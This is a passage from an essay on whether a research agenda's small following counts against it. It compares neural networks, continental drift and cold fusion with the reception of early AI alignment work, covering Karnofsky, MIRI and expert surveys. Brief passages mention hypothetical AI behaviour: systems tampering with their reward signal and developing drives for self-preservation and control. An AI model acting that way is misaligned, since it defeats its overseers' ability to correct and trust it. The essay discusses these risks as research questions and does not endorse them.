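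Again, the critics had reasons. Training a support vector machine is a convex problem, so its error has only one minimum, like a bowl, and the computer can be sure of finding the best solution. A neural network's error can have many minima, and training can get stuck in a poor one. LeCun replied that if networks worked well in experiments without a guarantee, the theory was at fault. But one researcher recalled that LeCun's ten-layer network did no better than simpler methods on the data then available. LeCun would answer that there wasn't enough data, which must have sounded like an excuse to critics.

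An outsider could have found some evidence that LeCun was right about data. His networks had learned to read handwritten postal codes in 1989, and banks later used the technology to check the amounts on cheques. In 2003 Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, called neural networks a powerful technology for classifying document images. Their most important advice was to use as large a training set as possible, and they enlarged their own by adding distorted copies of its images. These results covered a narrow range of tasks, though.

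### The hardware lottery

In 2012 Hinton and two students entered a contest to classify photographs. The organizers provided 1.2 million labelled images in 1,000 categories. One researcher recalled that the best rival systems made errors on about 27% of the images and Hinton's network on 17%. According to him, somebody asked LeCun whether the winning models were really different from those LeCun had invented in the 1980s, and LeCun replied that they were "exactly the same".

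This was an exaggeration, but the main changes were in data and computers. The contest had about 130 times as many images as the 9,298 LeCun had used for postal codes. By 2009, researchers had found that graphics processors (GPUs) could train some networks up to 70 times faster.

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase to describe an idea winning because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. Ordinary processors of the time did this mostly one step after another and lost time moving data to and from memory. GPUs, designed for graphics, do many simple calculations at once. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats. A year later, another team did the same job with two processor cores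 and four GPUs.

Symbolic AI had benefited from the lottery for decades. Its researchers worked in LISP and Prolog, programming languages well suited to logical rules but awkward for neural networks. Hooker says that designing a new chip typically costs $30–80 million and takes two or three years, so a few unfashionable laboratories could hardly have made their own. They had to wait until video game sales had funded suitable chips.

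The critics were partly right. With the computers and data of 1995, deep networks were hard to train and seldom worth the trouble, so a researcher who needed results within a few years had good reason to choose something else. But the critics were wrong to blame the method itself for these difficulties.

Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, so supporters of any failed agenda can use the hardware lottery as an excuse. The excuse is more credible if they named the missing tool in advance and could show their results improving as they got more of it. Neural network researchers had argued since the early 1980s that they needed computers that could do many calculations in parallel, and by 2003 they had evidence that more data helped.

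### What became of the majority

Symbolic AI declined despite its large share of the field. In the 1980s companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from specialists. An early example, MYCIN, used 600 rules to diagnose blood infections. According to Cardon and colleagues, expert systems were very complex and limited in performance, and customers had to buy expensive specialized computers while ordinary ones were getting cheaper. The market collapsed, and by the early 1990s the term "artificial intelligence" had almost disappeared from research.

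Someone who judged the two approaches by their shares of the field in 1980 would have backed the wrong one. Still, parts of symbolic AI proved useful to its successor. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos point out in *A narrowing of AI research?* (2022) that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined neural networks with traditional tree search, which explores possible sequences of moves.

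Deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, is now the majority approach. Zhou and colleagues found that AI topics became more equal in size until about 2012 and then began to grow less equal. Klinger and colleagues analysed preprints and concluded that the variety of topics had stagnated. They also found that research involving companies was less varied and more influential than academic research. Neither study covers the years since 2022, in which investment in large language models has grown enormously.

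A well-run field should become somewhat concentrated when one method starts to work much better than the rest. But Klinger and colleagues also describe a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which researchers have strong incentives to improve the dominant technology even when society would benefit from continued work on an alternative. Whoever develops the alternative spends the time and money, while much of the benefit goes to people who need it later.

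Hardware concentrates research further, because chip designers now build for methods that are already popular. Hooker's example is capsule networks, which are meant to help computers recognize objects from different angles. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the chips that most AI researchers use. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar worry about text diffusion, which writes a passage by gradually refining all of it. Chips optimized for Transformers, the design behind most language models, could lead researchers to neglect diffusion even if it would be better in the long run. A small share of AI research is therefore weaker evidence against an agenda if its methods run poorly on standard chips.

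Supporters of such alternatives can take hope from the history of neural networks. Klinger and colleagues quote a 2017 interview in which the AI researcher Joshua Tenenbaum took inspiration from back-propagation and said that his own work might need "another couple decades". He may be right, but because of survivorship bias, one famous late success is weak evidence about his chances.

### Continental drift

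In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and the two continents have matching rocks and fossils. Ancient glaciers had left traces in places that are now hot. Many geologists explained the shared fossils by land bridges that had sunk into the ocean. Wegener objected that continental rock is lighter than ocean-floor rock and so could not sink into it.

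Nobody seems to have counted Alfred Wegener's supporters, but they were a small minority in the United States and Britain. Continental drift was more popular in South Africa, where the geologist Alexander du Toit spent years comparing the local rocks with those of South America. Its small following in the United States therefore partly reflected the views of geologists who had never seen some of the best evidence.

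They had still considered the idea. Petroleum geologists held a symposium on it in New York in 1926, and several speakers attacked the theory. A major objection was that Wegener had no adequate mechanism. He had suggested that forces from the Earth's rotation and the pull of the Sun and Moon moved the continents. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too weak, and argued that the ocean floor was too strong for continents to plough through it. Wegener also relied on measurements that put Greenland's westward movement at metres a year, when the true rate is a few centimetres at most.

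Jeffreys was right about the forces, and geologists today agree that continents do not plough through the ocean floor. But he had refuted only one explanation of the movement, and the continents could have moved for another reason. By the early 1930s Arthur Holmes, a British geologist, had proposed that heat drives slow currents in the rock beneath the crust and that these carry the continents along. This was close to the modern view, but nobody could test it at the time. The historian Naomi Oreskes argues that American geologists also disliked how Wegener reasoned, because he seemed to start with a theory and collect facts to support it.

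The evidence that changed their minds came from magnetism. When lava cools, its magnetic minerals preserve the direction of the Earth's field. The field is roughly horizontal at the equator and vertical at the poles, and in between its angle to the horizontal, I, depends on the latitude λ:

tan I = 2 tan λ

An angle of 63° therefore means the rock formed at a latitude of about 45°. In the 1950s, British researchers used such measurements to trace the magnetic pole's apparent position over time. European rocks gave one path for the pole and North American rocks another. The Earth has only one north magnetic pole, so at least one of the continents must have moved. The two paths roughly coincide when the continents are placed back together, with the Atlantic closed.

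The ocean floor provided a second test. In the early 1960s the American geologist Harry Hess proposed that new floor forms at ridges in the middle of the oceans and spreads outwards, carrying the continents with it. Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews proposed a way to test this in 1963. The Earth's magnetic field occasionally reverses, so the spreading floor should preserve matching stripes of normal and reversed magnetism on both sides of a ridge. If the floor moves 4 centimetres a year on each side, a reversal 700,000 years ago should have left a boundary 28 kilometres from the ridge in both directions. Lawrence Morley, a Canadian geophysicist, had the same idea independently, but two journals rejected his paper. By 1966 ship surveys had found symmetrical stripes, and within a few years most geologists accepted that continents move.

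In 1930, the fact that so many specialists rejected continental drift was a good reason to think it less likely. But their best argument was against the forces Wegener proposed, and it didn't explain the matching rocks and fossils. Few people worked on drift partly because they could do little to settle the question. The magnetic instruments and ocean-floor surveys that eventually settled it mostly dated from the Second World War or later.

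### Cold fusion

Cold fusion attracted far more attention at the start than continental drift did in Wegener's lifetime. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a simple apparatus at the University of Utah. They passed an electric current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium entered a palladium electrode, and the apparatus seemed to give off more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. Within weeks, laboratories around the world tried to repeat the experiment. Hardly anyone had tested the claim yet, so this early popularity reflected how valuable the discovery would be if it were real.

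Most of these attempts found nothing. Physicists also objected that if ordinary deuterium fusion had produced the heat, Fleischmann and Pons should have detected far more neutrons. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they release about 6 × 10⁻¹³ joules on average, and about half the time they also release a neutron. One watt of heat therefore requires about 1.7 trillion fusions a second, which would produce more than 800 billion neutrons. Anyone standing nearby would receive a lethal dose of radiation within an hour or so. Fleischmann and Pons suggested that most of the heat came from an unknown nuclear process. Before the end of the year, a US Department of Energy panel advised against a special research programme, though it was open to modest funding for careful experiments.

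Cold fusion's small share of its field was strong evidence that it mattered little. Many of the scientists who abandoned it had tested it themselves, and they had good reason to hope for a positive result. If the effect were real and each competent laboratory had a 30% chance of seeing it, the chance that 20 independent laboratories would all fail would be 0.7²⁰, or less than 1 in 1,000.

Supporters replied that the conditions were hard to achieve. According to Discover's *What Is Cold Fusion?*, researchers at SRI International detected excess heat in the 1990s only when they had packed the palladium with hydrogen beyond a certain threshold, and keeping the metal in that state is difficult. If each laboratory had only a 2% chance of success, all 20 would fail 67% of the time. The failures would then be weak evidence against cold fusion, but a new laboratory would have little reason to expect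 success. A few positive reports do not settle the matter either, because small errors in measuring heat can produce them.

Cold fusion research continued. By 2019 its supporters had held more than 20 international conferences, and one of their websites advertised a library of 4,500 journal articles. Cold fusion had produced more papers than some respectable specialties.

That year a team from several institutions, with funding from Google, published *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019) in the journal *Nature*. The team wanted to find out whether scientists had dismissed the subject too early. Its experiments had yet to produce any evidence of the effect. The team concluded that "continued skepticism of cold fusion is justified", but that ruling the effect out entirely would require more work under the relevant conditions. It also learned more about metals that contain a lot of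 hydrogen, and the project had led to nine peer-reviewed papers by then.

The Breakthrough Institute's *Fusion Runs Hot and Cold* argues that universities have misjudged cold fusion for more than three decades, and denies that it is a pseudoscience without a technical basis. Supporters can point to serious experimenters and a large literature, but they still cannot tell a sceptical laboratory how to produce the heat reliably.

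In 2025 the same team reported a positive result in *Nature*. It fired deuterium ions into a palladium target, a known way to cause a little fusion, and raised the fusion rate by about 15% by using an electric current to push more deuterium into the metal from the other side. The device consumed far more energy than it released. In *The New World*, the science writer Philip Ball called the team "vindicated" in its view that hydrogen inside palladium was worth studying. The result does not support the 1989 claim, because the fusion came from the fast ions and the team detected it by its neutrons. But it shows that an agenda can lead to useful research even if its central claim is false.

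### Telling them apart at the time

An observer judging by size alone would have reached the same verdict on all three agendas. Each was small partly because experts had considered and rejected it, though for different reasons in each case.

| | Neural networks, 1975 | Continental drift, 1930 | Cold fusion, 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main objection | One layer cannot do some tasks, and nobody has a good way to train more | Wegener's forces are far too weak | Most laboratories cannot repeat the result, and the radiation is missing |
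| What the objection left open | Whether deeper networks could learn | Whether something else moved the continents | Whether the effect needs rare conditions |
| What later answered it | Back-propagation, then more data and GPUs | Magnetism in rocks and the ocean floor | Nothing so far |

Critics of neural networks and continental drift objected to a part that supporters could replace, such as a training method or a proposed force, whereas critics of cold fusion disputed the observation that the whole agenda was meant to explain. An observer could have noticed this difference at the time. It is less clear-cut than the table suggests, because supporters of cold fusion would say that they also had a replaceable part, the method of loading the palladium.

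Another possible sign is whether sceptics could check the results for themselves. Any geologist could examine the fossils that Wegener cited. Anybody could give a trained neural network new images and count its mistakes, even if only five laboratories could train one. That reliance on a few laboratories resembles cold fusion's reliance on special palladium, but sceptics of cold fusion had to trust the heat measurements or reproduce the entire experiment.

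Collaboration patterns may also have been informative. *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur, 2009) examined how researchers in a field become connected by writing papers together. In successful fields, initially separate groups joined into one large network. In "pathological" fields (the paper's example was cold fusion), this apparently never happened, despite hundreds of publications.

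In a later study, Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, describe the number of links between co-authors, E, by the formula

E = cNᵅ

where N is the number of authors and c and α are constants for each field. If α is 1, the number of links per author stays the same as the field grows. If α is higher, the network becomes denser. In nanotechnology α was 1.36, so doubling the number of authors raised the links per author by 28%. Only cold fusion had an α consistent with 1.

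Even a small field can show this sign. Research on cosmic inflation, the idea that the early universe expanded extremely fast, joined into one network when it had 114 authors, while sustainability science needed 6,285. But a dense network shows that people share methods and questions, which they can do even if their theory is false. String theory passed the test easily, with an α of 1.36, though no experiment has confirmed it. Cold fusion may have failed partly because its bad reputation made scientists avoid putting their names on papers with its supporters. And the test would not have helped with continental drift, since geologists in the 1920s mostly wrote alone.

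Ackermann (2006), in *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, looked for signs of failure in publications on cold fusion and on polywater, a supposed new form of water that turned out to be contaminated. The six signs include an influential early paper, authors from several disciplines, and rapid growth followed by rapid decline in the number of authors. Neural network research in 1988 also had an influential paper, authors from several disciplines and very rapid growth. The decline would distinguish a failure, but it is visible only afterwards.

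These comparisons all use agendas that are famous because of how they turned out, and three such cases cannot establish a rule. With so few, a sign can easily fit by luck. Suppose a sign has nothing to do with success and has a 50% chance of being present in each case. It has a 1 in 8 chance of being present in both successes and absent from the failure. Someone who tries ten independent signs of this kind has a 74% chance of finding at least one that fits. To test a sign properly, someone would have to choose it before learning how the agendas turned out.

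## How the argument was used against early alignment work

Nobody knows yet how dangerous advanced AI will turn out to be, so we can't check whether the critics of early alignment research were right, as geologists can with the critics of continental drift. We have to judge the alignment critics by their reasoning. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007, made his reasoning easier to judge than most. He argued that the field probably didn't deserve money because it lacked expert support, tested that argument over several years, and then published an account of why he had given it up.

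He was writing about the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues there argued that AI would one day far surpass humans and would probably destroy us unless somebody first worked out how to give it goals compatible with human values. In 2011 the institute was spending about $500,000 a year, and people kept asking GiveWell whether to donate to it.

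### The missing endorsements

Karnofsky interviewed MIRI's staff in 2011 and agreed that AI with the wrong goals could threaten humanity's existence and that AI with the right ones would be enormously beneficial. A year earlier, GiveWell (2010) had called it a shame that many people laughed off the subject. But Karnofsky doubted that MIRI's work would help. He said he knew too little about AI to put much weight on his own intuitions, so he looked at how people who "ought to know better" behaved. The famous ones mostly ignored MIRI's arguments, and the ones he knew personally mostly shared his doubts. He also saw few impressive achievements, such as patents, commercial products or publications outside philosophy.

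Karnofsky spelled out the reasoning behind this five years later, in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. It had three steps:

1. The more important a topic is, the more likely it is to have a community of recognizable experts.
2. The relevant experts did not endorse MIRI's arguments.
3. The likeliest explanation was that they had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to state them.

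He concluded that there were probably good reasons not to put money into the problem, even though he didn't know what they were.

The third step is the weak one, because Karnofsky could not tell from experts' silence whether they had strong objections and no time to write them down or had never read MIRI's work. He chose the first explanation because he already believed that ideas with so little acceptance were "probably that way for a reason".

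Other evidence was available by then, and it was mixed. In 2008, the field's main professional association, the AAAI, had convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who both later became well-known sceptics. The chairs' interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), describes overall scepticism about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about humans losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes the passage.

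So some leading researchers had considered the question and were not alarmed, which is much better evidence for Karnofsky's third step than silence was. Their judgement seems to have depended partly on how fast AI was advancing. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalls that the panel saw no great urgency and found the warnings from outside the field alarmist. He says that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had begun to work.

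The evidence on the other side came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. MIRI's staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days searching the San Francisco Bay Area for a good rebuttal to their ideas. He found none and became a donor. In a published conversation (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Tallinn said that the AI developers he had talked to "aren't necessarily aware of these issues". A donor's account of his own search is weak evidence, but it bears on the right question, whether the experts had examined MIRI's ideas.

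### The objections of 2012

A year later, Karnofsky thought he might have found the missing counterargument. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* distinguished tools from agents. A tool such as Google Maps compares possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to decide, while an agent would carry out the best action itself. Karnofsky thought that even very advanced AI could work like Google Maps, that this would be much safer, and that MIRI had ignored the possibility. Friends of his in technical fields found the idea intuitive, so it seemed a good candidate for why experts had stayed away.

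Karnofsky had two other main objections. MIRI hoped to develop a theory of safe goals before anyone built a powerful AI. He thought that even if 100 of the world's most able people checked such a theory and found no mistake, the chance of disaster would still be more than 90%, because nobody would have tested the theory in practice. He also thought it more than 90% likely that MIRI's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless once people knew how AI had developed.

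The same post listed faults in the organization. MIRI still had few impressive endorsements or achievements, and in 2009 it had lost more than a fifth of its annual budget to theft. MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft of the post and replied that he generally found the complaints either correct or not yet clearly answered.

The theft is evidence about how well MIRI managed its money. The lack of endorsements is evidence about its ideas only if the people who didn't endorse MIRI had examined them. Neither makes the problem less important, and Karnofsky didn't say it did. He called reducing risks to human survival a fairly promising area for philanthropy, but denied that people who care about a cause should therefore support the only organization working on it.

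Some of MIRI's supporters answered that the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. Both Karnofsky and MIRI's own staff rejected this extreme form of the portfolio argument.

### How he tested the inference

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began to meet more people who worked on AI. He got the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's topics, or reluctant to discuss them for fear of seeming unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks. His original argument had left out the possibility that experts with no objection to an idea might stay silent to protect their reputations. By June 2014 he was writing that the lack of activity probably did not come from justified confidence that nobody needed to act.

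That year the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of AI that greatly surpasses humans. Karnofsky had skimmed it before its release and thought its message very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. The book attracted a lot of favourable attention, though he says he would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore it or pan it. Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, agreed that aligning AI's goals with human values was a problem. Karnofsky read the critics, including AI researchers, and did not find them compelling. None of the AI researchers he read used his distinction between tools and agents. Friends in the field also told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

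This was a better test than silence, because a widely read book gave experts a reason to state any objections they had. Suppose Karnofsky had started 80% confident that strong objections existed. The chance that none would surface after such a book might be 20% if they existed and 90% if they didn't. Seeing none would lower his confidence to 47%, and a second, independent test with the same result would lower it to 16%.

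His second test was a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in early 2015, organized by the Future of Life Institute. He relied partly on reports from people who went. The attendees signed a broad open letter afterwards. He did not read it as an endorsement of Bostrom's arguments, but he decided that his guess about strong hidden counterarguments had been wrong.

The two tests were not fully independent, since the conference came out of the same wave of interest as the book. People who thought the subject silly were also less likely to attend a conference on it in Puerto Rico. Karnofsky himself judged the published criticisms to be weak, although in 2011 he had said that his judgement on such matters counted for little. He had learned a good deal about AI since then, but had also grown closer to the people whose ideas he was assessing. One of his housemates had worked at Bostrom's institute.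 Karnofsky acknowledges that his social circle played a part, though he thinks it was a relatively minor one.

He also changed his mind about tools and agents. Researchers were excited about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to obtain rewards, and this seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. Neural networks also made it very hard to see how a system reached its conclusions, whereas he had imagined an AI that showed its reasoning openly. He based this part of his reversal on evidence about AI, so it does not depend on what anyone thought of MIRI.

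### A topic without experts

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) concluded that no mainstream field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on risks from advanced AI. The questions were partly technical and partly social, were not directly connected to any recognizable near-term problem, and did not belong to a particular branch of computer science. This conclusion contradicts the first step of his old argument. If a topic can be important and have no experts, the lack of expert endorsements is hardly evidence against its importance.

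The conclusion is plausible, for much the same reason that a problem lying between two disciplines can have a small share of both. But it is also convenient for any group that experts have rejected. Once the recognized experts no longer count, the people who have thought longest about the topic become the authorities, and most of them already believed it was important. Karnofsky wrote that he knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about these risks than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

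Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, takes this further. He compares AI researchers who comment on safety to a cement expert who gives advice on where to put emergency exits, and he defines a sceptic as someone who doubts the consensus of the AI safety community. He is right that people who are skilled at building AI systems do not necessarily know how those systems might fail. But a consensus among people who chose to work on a danger is not much evidence that the danger is real, just as agreement among cold fusion researchers would not be much evidence that cold fusion works.

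Karnofsky's change of mind had large practical consequences because by 2016 he was running Open Philanthropy, a funder that had grown out of GiveWell. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he announced that it would make these risks a major priority. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution would arrive within 20 years. Few people with much experience of mainstream AI research were working on the risks. His main doubt had long been whether anybody could do useful work so far in advance, but by then he had seen enough concrete problems to think they could. One was how to design a system that would not simply tamper with its reward signal.

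He presented the decision as a bet and listed ways it could go wrong. His circle might be an echo chamber, and preventing catastrophic accidents might turn out to be fairly easy. In 2015 he had worried that he was too late, because the attention that had convinced him and a large gift from Elon Musk might mean the cause was no longer neglected.

Before the announcement, Open Philanthropy's staff asked to talk with 35 AI researchers and made a particular effort to reach sceptics. They had spoken to 25 by the time Karnofsky wrote. He reported that there were fewer strong sceptics than expected and that most of the researchers with a view seemed to support the plan. Most also seemed to have spent little time on the question.

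These conversations are good evidence of inattention but weaker evidence that the plan was right. Karnofsky said they had made him only slightly more positive. A few prominent researchers who he thought might be very sceptical had declined to talk, and some of the others may have been polite to a funder who was about to support research in their field. Anyone who discounts the 2011 silence of people who hadn't studied the problem should also discount the 2016 approval of people who hadn't studied it.

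### Lists of the worried and the unworried

While Karnofsky was asking researchers in private, journalists were telling the public that the people who actually built AI were unworried. Several articles made this point in response to warnings from Bill Gates, Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. *Popular Science* ran the headline "Bill Gates Fears AI, But AI Researchers Know Better". The articles mostly quoted the same few people, such as Ng and Yann LeCun.

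The blogger Scott Alexander answered with his own list in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (Slate Star Codex, 2015). It names ten prominent living researchers, including Russell, Richard Sutton and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, along with Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good. One of the ten, David McAllester, had also sat on the AAAI panel.

Alexander's list refutes the claim that no real AI researcher took the danger seriously. But neither his list nor the journalists' short list of sceptics can show how common either view was, because names alone don't give a proportion of the field. Alexander's criteria were also loose. He counted strong statements about extreme risk *or* about machines soon surpassing humans, so his list includes Hans Moravec, who looked forward to being surpassed.

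A commenter objected that people who expect superintelligence are more likely to go into AI, just as people who hope for life on Mars may be more likely to go into astrophysics. Alexander replied that if AI researchers are too biased to trust and everyone else is too ignorant, nobody is left to trust. Another reader answered that both groups could be unreliable. That is true, but then the sceptics can't use AI researchers' opinions either, and the articles had relied entirely on those opinions.

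Alexander also thought the two sides agreed about most of what mattered, and that their real dispute was about when to start working on AI risk. LeCun considered an AI uprising very unlikely and very far off, but still wanted people to think about it and design precautions. Eric Horvitz, the AAAI panel's co-chair, thought that even a small chance of such scenarios justified some time and effort. The believers wanted a few bright people to start on the problem and did not want to ban AI research.

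If he was right, the newspapers asked a poor question. A researcher who said "I'm not worried" might have meant that the danger was imaginary, that it was a century away, or that somebody else should look into it. Only the first would have been a reason to dismiss alignment research.

### Etzioni's survey

Etzioni tried to replace the lists with numbers. In March 2016 the AAAI sent a one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, an honour for sustained contributions to the field. The survey gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports 80 replies:

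| Answer | Share of replies | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under a headline saying that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and 92.5% of the replies fell into that category.

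Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that the survey had no question about a threat. Russell had taken part and answered "more than 25 years", and Etzioni had counted him among the people who saw no danger. Bostrom also expected superintelligence later than many of the experts he had surveyed. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni could just as well have announced that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. Few people would ignore a catastrophic effect of climate change just because it was more than 25 years away.

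They were right about the survey. Its third answer also grouped people who expected superintelligence in 30 years with people who expected it in 300, though the two groups might have very different views on whether to start work now. Only the 20 "never" replies clearly imply that there is nothing to prepare for.

Etzioni's reply, published below their article that November, did not address the missing question. He apologized for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said both sides agreed on judging claims about risk by data, that his article had offered unique data, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He thought "time will tell" on the remaining disagreements.

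Dafoe and Russell had better, though inconclusive, data. They cited Bostrom's survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, in which more than half of respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. But Alexander had warned that people who take human-level AI seriously may have been more likely to respond.

A larger survey that same year, AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, asked about danger directly. The median researcher gave advanced AI a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Most researchers did not expect a catastrophe, then, but nearly half wanted more safety research than there was, and only 11% thought the field already gave it too much priority. The small number of people working on safety was a misleading measure of what their colleagues thought of it, as it was for the economists who avoided kinds of research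 that they approved of.

### What experts had heard of by 2025

If researchers ignored the arguments for alignment work in 2011, they may have become familiar with them since. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, about two thirds of them academics. Just over three quarters (the paper gives both 77% and 78%) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 17% thought that safety work often slowed important progress and wasted time.

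Many of them did not know the field's basic ideas. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, and 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that systems with very different goals would all have reasons to preserve themselves and gather resources. People who knew the terms tended to worry more. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought that we could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

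Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, even in 2025 much of the field's distance from alignment research was due to inattention. The survey gives this explanation some support, but there are several reasons to doubt it.

People may have considered an idea without knowing the term for it. Only 21% of the experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, yet 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control. Even in their own subject, 43% had at most heard of "empirical risk minimization", a standard concept in machine learning.

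The link between knowledge and worry is also fairly weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks, so differences in one account for only about 5% of the differences in the other. Some of this link may exist because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field also gave each participant a short text to read, in most cases a warning about AI or technology, but opinions hardly changed. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, a good explanation should have changed more minds, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

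Citing only the 78% who agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks gives a misleading picture of the survey's other answers. In the same survey, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, and 42% agreed that human-level AI in science was too far off to be worth worrying about. If everybody answered all the questions, at least a fifth of respondents thought both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that people overstate them, which are compatible views. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted took part, and those interested in safety may have been more likely to do so. But the sample included too few safety researchers to explain the result, and academics agreed almost exactly as strongly as the sample as a whole.

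The sceptics of 2015 were wrong to say that real experts saw nothing to worry about. In the 2020s, many researchers know roughly what the alignment problem is, think somebody should work on it, and still believe that its advocates exaggerate. Karnofsky's later theory, that experts had mostly not engaged with the problem, is therefore too simple for this period.

### MIRI's research

Even if the problem is as important as MIRI said, MIRI's research may have been a poor way to work on it. Open Philanthropy examined this in 2016, when it considered a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI was then mainly pursuing a mathematical agenda called agent foundations. It had done full-time technical research for only about three years, so the lack of a breakthrough did not mean much, and the reviewers looked at intermediate results instead.

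MIRI chose five recent papers and results it considered particularly good. Technical advisers reviewed all five, and eight outside academics reviewed the four that were written up. One programme officer spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research and its relevance. Except for one paper, the reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. As a whole, it seemed comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers also agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's most capable systems.

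MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had much more time for discussion. If MIRI was right, their reaction was weak evidence about its progress. But then MIRI also could not show its progress to competent outsiders within a thorough review, and a funder can reasonably count that against an agenda. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work, perhaps because he understood it better or because he was more sympathetic to begin with.

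Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 instead of the larger sum. Part of its reasoning was that MIRI had written about aligning AI's values in depth as early as 2001, when very few others did. It also said that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid of being associated with MIRI. Some of the silence that Karnofsky noticed in 2011 may therefore have been a reaction to how MIRI communicated. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) reports that the funder later renewed its support at $3.75 million over three years.

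MIRI's later verdicts were harsher than the reviewers'. In December 2020 it announced that a largely private research effort it had begun in 2017 had mostly failed. In January 2024 it said it would prioritize policy and public communication over research, because it thought the alignment field was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe.

Karnofsky's doubts about MIRI's plan have held up much better than his inference from the experts' silence. In 2011 he compared working on the theory so early to trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use, and MIRI did not produce the theory it hoped for. He based those doubts on the plan itself, so he would have had the same reasons for them if a thousand people had worked at MIRI.

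MIRI's failure is evidence about the approaches of one small group. Most people who now work on AI safety use different approaches, so the failure does not show that alignment is intractable. It does not support the view that the problem is trivial either. MIRI stopped relying on research because it had come to see the problem as too hard to solve in the time available.

### Why growth is not vindication

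Alignment's early defenders can point to safety's fast-growing share of the papers at leading AI conferences, but that growth alone doesn't show that they were right.

Defenders of early alignment work had argued that a headcount was little evidence of the problem's importance, because most researchers had never examined it and some were afraid to be seen taking an interest. Many people who have joined the field since 2011 may also have done so for reasons unrelated to the problem's merits, such as grants, jobs and fashion. A defender who thought alignment's small share was no evidence in 2011 therefore can't treat its larger share today as proof that the problem is important.

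Karnofsky's decision also directly caused some of the growth. Open Philanthropy said in 2016 that one of its main goals was to increase the number of people working on these risks, and it funded some of them. Citing these researchers as independent confirmation that the cause was important therefore partly counts Karnofsky's judgement twice. Similarly, citing the small number of neural network researchers in the 1970s as independent evidence that their work mattered little partly counts earlier judgements against the field twice.

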